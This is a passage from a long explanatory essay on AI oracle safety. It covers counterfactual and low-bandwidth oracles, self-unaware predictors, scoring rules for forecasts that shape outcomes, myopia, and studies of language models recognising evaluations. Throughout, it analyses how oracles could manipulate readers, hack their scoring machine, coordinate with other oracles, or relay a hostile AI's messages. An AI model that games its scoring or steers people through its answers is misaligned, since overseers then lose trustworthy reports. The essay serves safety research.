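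Using old data is not quite equivalent to erasure, because old data contain no case in which the model's own forecast could have changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that this leaves it unclear what the model will do once people start reading its forecasts. It may forecast what will happen given that the forecast is published, or what would have happened without a forecast. For company 20 those forecasts are 10.5 and 6, and both approaches fit the old data equally well. Erasures remove this ambiguity because the scored questions come from a period in which people usually do read the answers.

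The match also has an expiry date. Once a developer retrains a popular forecasting model on last month's questions, some of the outcomes will include reactions to last month's forecasts. The developer would have to drop those questions, or hold back some answers at random, and the second option is the counterfactual oracle again. (Even the old questions aren't free of influence, since the public could see the prediction market's own prices at the time. But that influence came from other forecasters, so the model gets no credit for it.)

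Christiano has questioned whether erasures are needed. Ordinary training selects the parameters that best fit a fixed record. People may have read some of the forecasts in that record, but training doesn't reward any candidate parameters for having changed it. Such a predictor drifts towards self-consistent forecasts without searching for the most predictable outcome, and Christiano didn't see why that drift should be bad.

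Armstrong answered with a case in which a predictor of this kind comes to believe something false because of its own forecasts. Suppose the outcome depends on the forecast, and a forecast of either about 0.71 or about −0.71 would come true if made. By accident, the first few outcomes are high in even hours and low in odd hours. The predictor picks up the pattern and forecasts 0.71 in even hours and −0.71 in odd ones. Every forecast comes true, so the data seem to confirm that the hour affects the outcome, though only the forecasts do. Armstrong had at first thought such a predictor very unlikely to hit on a seriously manipulative answer, but he later gave up that view.

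### The low-bandwidth oracle

With the second design, people read every answer and the reward depends on what happens next. The oracle therefore does choose its answers for their effects, and is an agent in the sense used here. The protection comes from the list of permitted answers, which the operators fix in advance. They leave out any answer that could do serious harm, whatever the oracle's reason for picking it. An answer picked from a list of 32 carries at most five bits of information (2⁵ = 32), which leaves very little room for blackmail or a persuasive speech.

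The operators must also settle the reward for each answer before they ask the next question, even if judging the answer takes a year. Otherwise the oracle could use one answer to increase its reward for the next. The question must also have a best answer that stays the best after it is announced. Operators can ask which of 32 files contains the worst programming error, because naming the file doesn't move the error. They can't ask which of 32 roads will be emptiest at five o'clock, because drivers will fill whichever road the oracle names.

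Armstrong later compared several designs in a simulation. The oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, its published forecast shifts the outcome, and its penalty is the squared error. Two forecasts, −2 and 4, are self-consistent, but outcomes scatter much more widely around 4. Armstrong also set the penalty to zero for a forecast of 2.5, to represent an answer that hacks the scoring or tricks a person.

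| Oracle | Forecast it settled on |
|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs; stuck at −5 in the rest |
| Tries 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs; −3 in the rest |
| Tries 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheat |
| Counterfactual, with an erasure one turn in ten | 1, the correct forecast for the unread case |

The short list kept the oracle away from the cheat because 2.5 wasn't on it. A designer who doesn't know where the cheats are has to hope for the same luck or inspect every item, which is feasible for a list of 11 but not for all possible paragraphs. The list did less for accuracy. In about half the runs, the oracle announced −3, which produced an outcome of −4. Outcomes in that region don't scatter, and a forecast that always misses by one receives the same penalty as a correct forecast whose outcome scatters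 by one.

### Joining short answers

Suppose operators trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the other five.

The operators have checked the 32 messages that each oracle can send, but not the 1,024 combinations, one of which may be dangerous even though both its halves are harmless. If the combined message gets both oracles released, both collect the maximum reward, so each has a reason to supply its half. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. The first oracle then earns its reward by being right about its own half, and its run ends before the second half exists.

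This works only for questions that can be split into parts whose answers can be checked separately. Experts can confirm one programming error before they ask where the next one is, but they can't confirm the first half of a password, because a password works only as a whole.

### A contest for questions

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either oracle. *Contest*, his announcement, gives the example of a funder who has a million AI safety projects to choose from and wants to know which would do best. Neither oracle can handle this question as it stands.

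For the low-bandwidth oracle, the funder asks which team to support, picks a second team at random, and funds both. After a year the funder judges which did better, and the oracle gets its reward if its choice won. For the counterfactual oracle, the funder promises to fund two teams chosen by lottery after an erasure and compare them a year later. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. With a million teams, the lottery would pick the oracle's favourite about once in 500,000 erasures. No system could learn the task from such rare results, so the question suits only an oracle that already predicts research well from other evidence.

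*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, published in June 2020, gave the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on an alignment research forum over a future period if nobody sees its prediction. A program scores the prediction by its similarity to the posts that researchers actually write. This gives the users some of their own future work early. Another AI might have written some of those posts to manipulate people, so a private forum was suggested. The oracle might also find text that fools the similarity program, in which case a cruder measure would be safer.

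He extended the idea to newspapers and journals, which could give advance notice of disasters. But he noted that the oracle can't warn of a disaster severe enough to disable its own scoring machine, so a run of forecasts that predict no disaster might be falsely reassuring. In a simpler entry by another participant, the oracle forecasts every open question on the forecasting site Metaculus that closes before a set date, and is scored by the points it would have won.

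In a third entry by Wei Dai, the oracle predicts which action a committee would recommend, and a machine carries it out. The committee can ask for the likely results of several actions and then choose between them. Although the oracle ignores the effects of its answers, the whole system is an agent, and its safety depends on the committee and the surrounding code as well as the oracle's design.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed that after an erasure a person should answer the question themselves, with the oracle's help on sub-questions. The oracle's score would depend on how closely its answer matched the person's. This might let people build up answers to questions too hard for any of them alone. But if the oracle's answers to the sub-questions must also go unread, to keep it from shaping the person's answers, people must answer every question in the tree themselves.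 With ten sub-questions to each question and four levels below the first, that is more than 11,000 questions.

Two people shared the $350 for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S suggested asking for the most important criticism of a plan to build safe AI. The oracle picks one line of thought from a list, the planners spend equal time on that and on a random alternative, and the oracle gets its reward if they find its choice more useful. Wei Dai's entry asks where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now being planned. It allows a very large number of answers, one for every place and type of search. He himself described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", which shows that limiting an oracle's output doesn't limit what its owners do with the answer.

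Another entry uses the low-bandwidth oracle to pick which of several courses of action would have the best consequences, and judges score the results later. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that the oracle would avoid recommending an action that would stop a hostile AI from gaining power if that AI, once in power, would give the oracle full marks. Even a single harmless-looking choice from a list can do great damage if the decision is important enough.

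### Several oracles at once

The derivation for the counterfactual oracle assumes that an erasure leaves the world without an answer. This assumption fails if two companies each run such an oracle and ask both about the same thing, because each oracle is then scored on occasions when its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. Rubi and Johannes give semiconductor prices as an example. With company 20, the first oracle's best forecast is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's, and the second's is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the first's. Both conditions hold only when both oracles print 10.5. Each design works as intended, but neither oracle would have produced that forecast alone.

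A shared random device that hides both answers at once would restore the unread world. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post names the lack of such coordination as the cause of the problem. It would require rival firms, and perhaps rival governments, to lose their answers at the same moment. If they draw separately at a rate of one in ten, ten oracles all fall silent together once in ten billion questions. (Oracles that reason alike might also coordinate without any contact between them, which depends on whether each cares about anything beyond its present score.)

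A participant called cousin_it won $150 in the contest for pointing out a related flaw, which appears when oracles' forecasts overlap in time. He had proposed that, after an erasure, the users write the most useful message they can to themselves a week earlier, and that the oracle predict this message. During the week when the answer goes unread, the users might consult a second oracle that looks a week further ahead, and so on, so that information passes back along the chain from the distant future. If a hostile AI would arise at the far end and take control of what the users write, it could write a message that helps bring it about sooner. Each oracle would pass this message back by predicting accurately.

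There are partial answers to this. The hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to help a counterpart in a world where no erasure took place, and it might choose not to. Users could also agree to consult no oracle for N days after an erasure on an N-day forecast, which would limit the chain to one link. Since erasures are rare, a kind of insurance could compensate whoever has to wait. But a hostile AI that arose within the period of a single forecast could still use that one link. A great deal would have to go wrong first, but the scenario shows that an accurate forecast of a dangerous text is itself dangerous.

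### Can the oracle cheat the scoring machine?

When Wei Dai restated the design, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that the oracle can't interfere with its own scoring. A physical machine computes the score, and the design relies on that machine being too hard to hack. Confinement also relies on a machine being too hard to hack, and in both cases the system may be searching for ways around the precautions.

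Wei Dai replied that the risk should at least be much smaller than usual, because the machine only stores an output and measures its distance from an independently made label. Further discussion made him less confident. Training might produce a system that tries to reduce the true distance between its output and the label, or one that tries to reduce the number the machine records. The two behave identically as long as nobody tampers with the machine, so developers can't tell from behaviour in training which one they have. Even the first kind might reduce the distance by changing the label. The developers would need a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it does, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

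Another argument put to Turner was that ordinary gradient descent doesn't favour tampering that never happens in training. That is true, but if the precautions hold throughout training, gradient descent doesn't discourage a cheating oracle either.

Wei Dai also disputes the claim that the two designs are "both safe and useful" for other reasons. Suppose somebody asks the oracle about an election ten years away, and the oracle expects a hostile government to control the official record by then. The best-scoring answer is whatever that government will enter in the record, and the oracle might print text that serves the government. Limiting the oracle to short-range forecasts reduces this danger but rules out many of the questions that people most want to ask. An oracle that can't predict people exactly may also approximate them, and an approximated person may have values that no real person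 holds.

Rubi and Johannes see the remaining weakness as this kind of training's effect on what the oracle knows, since erasures can produce a system that understands people will read its answer but gets no reward from that. They think such a system is much easier to build than an oracle that is unaware of its own influence. But they would prefer the unaware oracle, because a system that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep from doing harm.

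## An oracle without a model of itself

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed an unaware oracle in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). It would learn a model of the world purely by prediction, and that model would not represent the system's own computation as part of the world. Byrnes called the proposal brainstorming and later withdrew parts of it.

The system learns by filling in blanks. Developers hide pieces of a large body of data, such as the text and video on the internet. The system guesses the missing pieces, and training adjusts it towards the right answers. One of his examples is a future descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

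Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model has no special entry for the system, its parts or its effects. The model can still contain many facts about the machine. If the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news reports that a research project uses that supercomputer. But it won't conclude that the project is "me", because its model has no "me" to connect the project to. Byrnes contends that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person point of view.

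He sketched an admittedly unrealistic way to build one. Programmers write a vast collection of candidate world models, none with an entry for "my actions" or "my knowledge". A simple controller runs them all forward and gives more weight to those that predicted the next bit of data. After 100,000 years of video, the controller outputs the best model. For a practical system, he hoped programmers could label every variable as describing either the world or the system's own workings, and then prove that the two kinds never mix.

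One commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one. Byrnes had at first counted any program that computes an answer without further input as self-unaware, but he retracted this. He also conceded that a simple learning procedure might pick out a predictor that has a model of itself.

### Asking it a question

The oracle has no concept of being asked a question, so users query its world model with ordinary code. To look for a cancer cure, the code searches for the most probable course of events in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The result might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. The program writes this to disk and stops, and people then try the combination.

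The scenario may leave out something important. In Byrnes's example, a "cure" turns out to be a plague that wipes out humanity. To guard against this, he would check that the scenario's probability isn't extremely small and ask further questions about the therapy's effects on lifespan and the environment.

Another commenter explained why this design should prevent the oracle from choosing answers for their effects. To choose answers this way, an agent needs a world model with a free slot for its own action and a criterion for comparing the results of different actions. The forecaster in the bank example uses both to find that 1.0 scores better than 0.6. Without the slot, it couldn't make this comparison, however well it modeled depositors.

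The commenter added that storing the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" wouldn't turn a predictor into an agent. A system that chooses its text for the consequences it predicts is an agent even without that sentence. So keeping a system ignorant of itself is at most one way to keep the slot out of the model, and there may be others.

### Reading about itself

Suppose the cancer cure works and newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico found it. The oracle reads the reports and starts to model that oracle like anything else, perhaps with the help of its own published source code. It can't simulate itself perfectly, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end, but it can make a fair guess at the output. If users now ask about Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle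 and receive a certain treatment plan. The oracle is then predicting its own answer and the effects of that answer, but nothing in its model identifies them as its own.

In the bank example, the chance of failure is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. Let r be the oracle's estimate of what "the oracle in Mexico" will publish. Its own forecast is then

p = 0.3 + 0.5r.

If r is 0.7, the oracle forecasts 0.65. If it reads that number in the newspaper and expects 0.65 for the next such bank, it forecasts 0.625. Repeating this moves its forecasts towards 0.6, the self-consistent forecast. If it has learned that the oracle in Mexico is always right, it can reach 0.6 in one step, because only that forecast is right once published. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* similarly argues that a belief in very good predictors could produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

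The oracle never compares 0.6 with 1.0 to pick the forecast with the better score. This kind of prediction therefore brings back self-consistent forecasts but not, by itself, steering. However, when several forecasts would come true, as in the bank run, the oracle's starting estimate determines which one it gives. If journalists have called the oracle in Mexico gloomy, the oracle may settle on 0.9 and ruin the depositors, even though nothing selected that forecast for its effect.

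Byrnes noticed a worse possibility: if the oracle expects the oracle in Mexico to manipulate its readers, it will predict a manipulative answer and print it. He thought this extremely unlikely, because the belief would be a "bizarrely specific modeling error that came out of nowhere". He seems to have dismissed it too quickly, since an oracle that reads the whole internet could easily get the belief from the many stories and papers about manipulative oracles.

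As a precaution, he would ask for the least improbable scenario in which a group without access to any AI oracle finds the cure. This resembles the question put to the counterfactual oracle, and the answer can mislead readers in the same way.

### Errors that come from not knowing

Ignorance of its own influence can also make a predictor less accurate. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes describes people who secretly watch a learning system's expectations about share prices. When it keeps expecting a price to rise, they buy the shares, which pushes the price up. When it expects a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against shares. Its forecasts of a rise therefore tend to come true and its forecasts of a fall often fail, so it gradually stops forecasting falls.

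The system has learned something false about shares because it doesn't know that anyone is acting on its forecasts. Byrnes suggests not reading its expectations while it learns, not acting on them in ways that affect its data, or telling it what people have read. The last option would let it learn the true cause, but the 2019 design rules out telling it in the first person. A news report about "the oracle in Mexico" could also let it learn the cause, but only if the system models that oracle well.

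A predictor might even choose an answer for its effect without any concept of itself. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, also from 2019, Byrnes imagines a system that has to name a promising material for solar cells. The developers then immediately feed it journal articles on whichever material it names. The articles about pyrite are confusing, while those about hematite are clear. A system that judges whole stretches of text by their coherence might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow will be easier to predict. It only has to learn which articles follow which word.

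A commenter called interstice replied that a system with consistent probabilities wouldn't make this mistake. Suppose the system gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6, followed by one of 100 equally likely articles, and "hematite" a probability of 0.4, followed by one of two equally likely articles. Each hematite text then has a probability of 0.2, and each pyrite text 0.006, so a search for the single most probable text returns one about hematite. But the pyrite texts still add up to 0.6, so a system that samples its answer from those probabilities answers "pyrite" 60% of the time. Byrnes accepted the logic but expected practical systems to use shortcuts that sometimes get this wrong.

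Selection doesn't require a self-model either, as the forecasting programs in the hundred towns showed. Byrnes granted that any program can produce a useful effect in the real world by chance and then repeat it, but he thought this was much easier to control than planning with foresight.

He also thought that the usual way of training neural networks gives some protection, because it calculates how the score would change if the program ran exactly as written. Suppose a certain pattern of calculation happens to raise the score by corrupting the memory that stores it. Trial and error would keep that pattern, but the usual method ignores the corruption, so it is as likely to drop the pattern as to keep it.

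### Whether hard questions require self-knowledge

To answer a hard question, a system has to work out what it knows, where the gaps are and which of its conclusions are uncertain. This reasoning about its own thinking is close to thoughts that the design is supposed to prevent, such as that more computers would fill the gaps faster. One commenter made the simpler point that a system that affects the world will often predict it better if it knows it has an effect.

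Byrnes originally replied that people could supply the self-knowledge in the third person. They could describe a self-unaware oracle to the system and ask how scientists might improve such a machine, or they could record the system during a calculation and feed it the video. Programmers could also write a separate mechanism to decide which parts of the world deserve closer study. This would be slower than having a system improve itself, but he thought it good enough, especially if the oracle could help design a safe agent.

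He gave up much of this position within about two weeks. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), he conceded that a system without reflective information might be worse at modelling the world, because knowing how one came to believe something is useful. He also no longer thought the ignorance was necessary. He proposed instead that developers fix the training data and their order in advance, stop all learning before the first question, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI.

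Later that August Byrnes became less confident in this too. A system that looks for patterns everywhere might notice that its own processing resembles what it has read about AI, and work out how people use such systems. He considered removing all information about AI from the data, but this seemed impossible to him. (A commenter on the original proposal had worked for an advertising company that could narrow any record in its anonymised data down to about three people, even though the data met the European legal standard.) Byrnes also considered an overseer that deletes the connection as soon as it forms, but saw no way to build one. He still liked self-unawareness but couldn't define it precisely.

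By 2021 he regarded the term "self-awareness" as his first and biggest mistake. He now wanted a system in which no step of the computation happens because of its expected effects outside the computation. Such a system may have a lot of information about itself. Developers could give it a record of its own internal activity and have it predict that activity like any other data, as long as it doesn't try to change what it will see next.

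Byrnes thought that training on prediction doesn't push a system to act on the outside world, but he admitted that this doesn't guarantee it won't. As a counterexample, he gave people who believe they live in a computer simulation and try to influence whoever runs it. A critic objected that training might produce a deceptive planner because that is the simplest system that predicts well. Byrnes answered that a predictor that can't plan in the real world should be simpler still and score just as well, though he wasn't certain.

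He moved on mainly because he had come to believe that prediction alone probably wouldn't produce human-level AI and that developers would also need reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. The predictor would then be one part of an agent, and proving that part safe would do very little to make the whole agent safe. His later work, described in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, is about what reward such an agent should have.

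### What language models know about themselves

Experiments on language models give some idea of how hard it would be to keep a system ignorant of itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it always took the riskier of several economic choices, but which never described this behaviour. When the researchers asked the model about itself, it described itself as inclined to take risks. Another model, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure. Some models could detect that they had a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, but they couldn't normally name the trigger.

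In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have knowledge of their own internal states. He recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, so the ability exists but is unreliable.

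Models are better at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

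These results are weaker evidence about Byrnes's oracle than they may seem, because companies train chat models to speak as "I" and tell them that they are AI systems, while a pure predictor gets no such training. But the study of risky choices counts against relying on censored data, since the model learned a fact about itself that no training example stated. Developers would also need a way to confirm that a system is still ignorant of itself, and a system could make a connection without mentioning it.

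The counterfactual oracle doesn't have this weakness, because it can know everything about the procedure and still be unable to tell which answers will be scored. Training on resolved questions is more vulnerable, because a model that can tell them from unresolved ones could treat them differently. LawZero's researchers avoid relying on the model's ignorance by having Scientist AI model its own released answers as events in the world.

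## What a forecaster does when it is scored on accuracy and its forecasts are read

A forecaster that models its published answers as events in the world can predict how people will react to them. If developers score it only on accuracy, it can use that knowledge to get a better score. In the bank example, the forecaster predicted that the bank was certain to fail, when the probability of failure after that forecast was 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues investigated how general the problem is.

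### The pull away from honesty

For a yes-or-no event, every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function G, a curve that bends upwards. G(p) is the score that the forecaster expects if it reports p and p is the true chance. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line lies below the curve everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. For squared error, with the sign flipped so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p).

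Now suppose that people read the forecast, and write f(p) for the chance of the event once a newspaper has printed p. The expected score becomes

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p),

and its slope, the rate at which it changes as the forecast rises, is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The term with f(p) − p pulls the forecast towards the truth, while the term with f′(p), which measures how strongly readers react, pulls it towards outcomes that earn a high score. At a self-consistent forecast, f(p) equals p, so only G′(p)f′(p) remains. Unless that forecast is 0 or 1, it can maximize the expected score only if one of these two factors is zero. This means that either readers don't react to small changes in the forecast, or the forecast is at the minimum of G, which is 0.5 for squared error.

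For the bank, the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, G′ is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, and f′ is 0.5. The slope is their product, 0.1, so the forecaster can raise its expected score by going above 0.6. Even when the self-consistent forecast is exactly 0.5, it has the worst expected score of any forecast if readers' reactions move the outcome's probability by more than half of any change in the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest. If the readers' response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

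### How large the error gets

An error that almost always exists could still be tiny. Where the score peaks between 0 and 1, its slope is zero, and rearranging gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The gap between the forecast and the true chance equals the readers' influence multiplied by a number that depends only on the forecast and the scoring rule. For squared error that number is p − 0.5, where p is the forecast, so it never exceeds one half. If readers' reactions move the true chance by a fifth of any change in the forecast, the forecast can be wrong by up to ten percentage points. The error is that large when the self-consistent forecast, the one that would match the true chance after being read, is 0.875. The forecaster then announces 1.0, and the true chance is 0.9.

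The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, does better than squared error. Its number never exceeds about 0.22. Under this rule the bank forecaster announces roughly 0.82, and the bank then fails with probability 0.71. For a weaker bank, whose self-consistent forecast is 0.7, it announces about 0.90. Depositors can still tell from these forecasts which bank is in more trouble, whereas under squared error both banks get a forecast of 1.0.

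To see what happens with more outcomes, the researchers drew 1,000 random response functions for questions with five possible answers, and 948 of the runs finished in time. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The average error was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one answer to another. Error correlated somewhat more strongly with how lopsided the self-consistent forecast was (0.41) than with how strongly readers reacted (0.31). The simulation shows that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but not how common they would be in practice, since nobody claims that real readers behave like random functions.

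### Changing the scoring rule

The error depends on the scoring rule, so a designer can look for a rule that reduces it. For yes-or-no questions, one such rule uses the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp). Its number is 1/K at every forecast, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

| Scoring rule | Forecast with the best score | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
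| Squared error | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Exponential, K = 50 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The drawback is very uneven stakes. With K = 50, a small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues liken this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in some cases and a few cents in others, and warn that an AI trained this way may forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that no other rule avoids the problem, because the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

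With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Some misreports always reduce the forecaster's expected score only slightly, and readers may respond to one of them in a way that makes the outcome easier to predict. Even when readers have little influence on the outcome, the remaining error is at least proportional to that influence. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation even for yes-or-no questions, and constructed a simple class of rules that deters it in a model with audits.

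A more recent proposal targets the part of the penalty that comes from unpredictability, which the forecaster cheats to shrink. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, estimate the unpredictable part from the outcomes and take it out of the score. Suppose the newspaper prints 1.0 for ten similar banks, and eight of them fail. The corrected penalty is

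(0.8 − 1.0)² − (0.8 × 0.2)/9 ≈ 0.022,

where the subtraction allows for chance variation in a sample of ten. Over many such batches the penalty averages 0.04 for a forecast of 1.0 and zero for a forecast of 0.6, so the honest forecast wins.

This requires at least two independent outcomes for each forecast. A lender with thousands of similar loans has them, but nobody has them for a single election or war, and forecasts of those events influence people most. The penalty is also zero for every self-consistent forecast, so it can't distinguish between them.

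### Learning that ignores the readers' reaction

Ordinary training may avoid the exaggeration without any special rule. Suppose a learner publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome, and then adjusts itself based on how a slightly different forecast would have scored against that outcome. This calculation treats the outcome as fixed, although the forecast helped to cause it. On average, the adjustment follows only G″(p)(f(p) − p), the part of the slope that moves the forecast towards the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a learner settles on a self-consistent forecast if it starts close enough to one and readers' reactions are weak enough. A prediction market also ends up near a self-consistent forecast if no single trader has much influence.

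The exaggeration returns if the training method tries different forecasts and keeps those that score best after publication. For example, if a learner records the average score of each published forecast, 1.0 will have the highest average for the bank. Developers using the same scoring rule on the same bank could therefore get an honest forecaster or an exaggerating one, depending on the training method.

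Choosing the learner's training method carefully may not be enough, because an outer loop that copies the best performers can bring back the incentive to influence outcomes, as it did in the 2020 experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues argued that the same can happen in forecasting. If a developer compares many learning algorithms by their total score over a long run of published forecasts, the search favours algorithms that exploit readers, even if every one was designed to treat outcomes as fixed. Their argument rests on how the search works, and they didn't test it on large models. An inexpensive precaution would be to choose between algorithms using only outcomes that none of their forecasts could have affected.

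### Which self-consistent forecast?

Suppose a developer succeeds in building a forecaster that gives only self-consistent forecasts. In the bank run, where a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be correct if given, it still has to give one of the three.

A forecaster that picks the forecast with the highest expected score will never pick 0.6, because G bends upwards and so at least one of the outer forecasts always scores better than any forecast between them. Squared error leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied. The exponential rule, which fixed the exaggeration, strongly favours the higher number. If p is the chance of a bank run, that rule rewards the forecast that ruins the depositors. If the designer had instead defined p as the chance that the bank survives, the same rule would have rewarded the forecast that keeps the bank open and saves them.

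Rubi and Johannes give an example with two self-consistent forecasts for outcome A, 80% and 30%. A forecaster that maximises its expected score announces 80%, because the expected squared error is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 30%. A forecaster that only reports its own estimate could announce either, so it needs some other way to choose. They suggest that it might output the first self-consistent forecast it finds. That forecast would at least not have been selected for its effect, but it could still be a terrible choice.

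In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong argues that a tiny mismatch between ordinary forecasts and ordinary outcomes can push the self-consistent forecast very far from anything normal. For example, suppose a charity appeal would raise £10,000 if nobody published a forecast. One rich donor enjoys proving forecasters wrong and always tops up the total to £1 more than the published figure, until the total reaches £1 million and the donor's money runs out. Every forecast below £1 million is then wrong by £1, and the only correct forecast is £1 million. That outcome is good for the charity, but the same effect can be harmful. If a gang likes to embarrass the police by committing one more burglary than forecast, the only correct forecast is the largest number of burglaries the gang can manage.

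People expect the outcome with a forecast to resemble the outcome without one. Armstrong points out that this intuition assumes forecasts don't change behaviour much. In his post on sequence predictors, he notes that people have no idea what the self-consistent forecast is unless they understand the structure of the situation very well.

Armstrong says that whether a real forecaster would reach such an outcome depends on how self-fulfilling the strange outcomes are compared with mundane ones, and on how well the AI can explore them. In the charity example, an error of £1 barely lowers the score, so a forecaster has little to gain from searching for the exact answer. A forecaster trained on past appeals has also never seen a total near £1 million. But if it always forecast the last total, its forecast would rise by £1 with every appeal and reach that level after 990,000 appeals, or fewer if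 the public responded more strongly to forecasts.

Rubi and Johannes offer some reassurance. If an oracle predicted that its readers would do something and regret it, they would mostly not do it, and the forecast would be false. Forecasts that stay accurate once people read them should therefore tend to look good to those readers. A forecast only has to look good enough for readers to go along with it, so accuracy scoring doesn't reward the oracle for making it look even better at the expense of being good. They admit that this argument fails when readers can't see that their own actions cause the harm, and when the harm comes from everyone acting sensibly at once. For example, no shareholder likes a forecast of falling share prices, but each one who believes it has a reason to sell, and the selling lowers prices.

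### What good training scores leave open

In Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an inventor designs a machine to predict everything, from the weather to politics. An engineer in the story explains that the machine has no basis for seeking self-fulfilling prophecies, because for this machine an answer and the expected observation are the same thing. The probability of the observation given the answer is therefore the probability of an event given itself, which is always one, so no answer looks more self-fulfilling than another.

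The engineer describes a machine that forms an estimate and prints it. Such a machine would not search for the forecast of 1.0 in the bank example. But developers who train a system on data don't write its inner workings, so the engineer can't just assume that it works this way.

Rubi and Johannes point out that a developer can't tell from good scores on historical data whether a system reports its honest estimate or works out which report will earn the best score. The system's own forecasts never affected those data, so both kinds of system give identical answers throughout training. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether training produces a consequence-blind oracle.

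They do think honest reporting has an advantage. Both systems have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must then calculate what to report. That extra calculation changes nothing throughout training, so a learning process that favours simpler solutions should leave it out. This seems a good reason to expect honest reporting more often than not, but it is no guarantee, because nobody knows exactly which solutions count as simple for a large neural network.

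A consequence-blind system can still reach a self-consistent forecast by modelling a machine just like itself, as Byrnes's oracle could with "the oracle in Mexico". To prevent this, Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle assume that readers see a much simpler oracle's answer instead of its own. If the simple oracle gives 0.5 for the bank, the real one prints 0.55. This leaves only one possible answer, so there is no choice between self-consistent forecasts. However, that answer is slightly wrong once people read it, and somebody has to pick the simple oracle.

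### Short-sighted forecasters

An oracle is myopic if it optimizes only the score of its current answer. Rubi and Johannes consider myopia "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle.

An oracle that isn't myopic can gain by changing which questions people ask it. One that maximizes total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions and might give a wrong answer today to get them, while one that minimizes total error benefits when people stop asking. Both goals fit the training data as well as myopia does. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on randomly chosen occasions when its answer is hidden, but this doesn't remove the incentive. If it optimizes for future scores, it could distort the unscored answers that people read in order to get easier questions later.

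A related problem arises with forecasts that take a long time to resolve. An oracle might aim to make the best forecast it can today, or it might aim for today's forecast to look right in hindsight. An oracle with the second aim has a reason to use its later answers to make the earlier forecast come true if people consult it again before the outcome is known. Historical data contain no such opportunities, so they can't be used to tell the two aims apart either.

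Myopia isn't enough to make a forecaster honest. The bank forecaster that announces 1.0 is perfectly myopic, since it optimises only its score on that one bank. Myopia confines the manipulation to the event being forecast. Rubi and Johannes think this may be close to sufficient for safety, depending on how dangerous it is for an oracle to optimise its choice among self-consistent forecasts. That seems reasonable for a forecast about one bank, but a single answer about who will govern a country in ten years leaves room for a great deal of manipulation.

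A commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, so there was no need to discuss alternatives. The reply was that myopia is more likely than not, but that nothing in the training process pushes towards it and no current method can check for it. Another commenter was working on a test for myopia in language models, but it covered only one definition of the term and the main experiment was unfinished.

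### Forecasters that reason alike

The influence discussed so far is causal and works mainly through the oracle's readers. Some decision theorists think an agent should also consider what its choice reveals about the choices of other agents that reason the same way. They call this acausal influence, because no signal passes between the agents.

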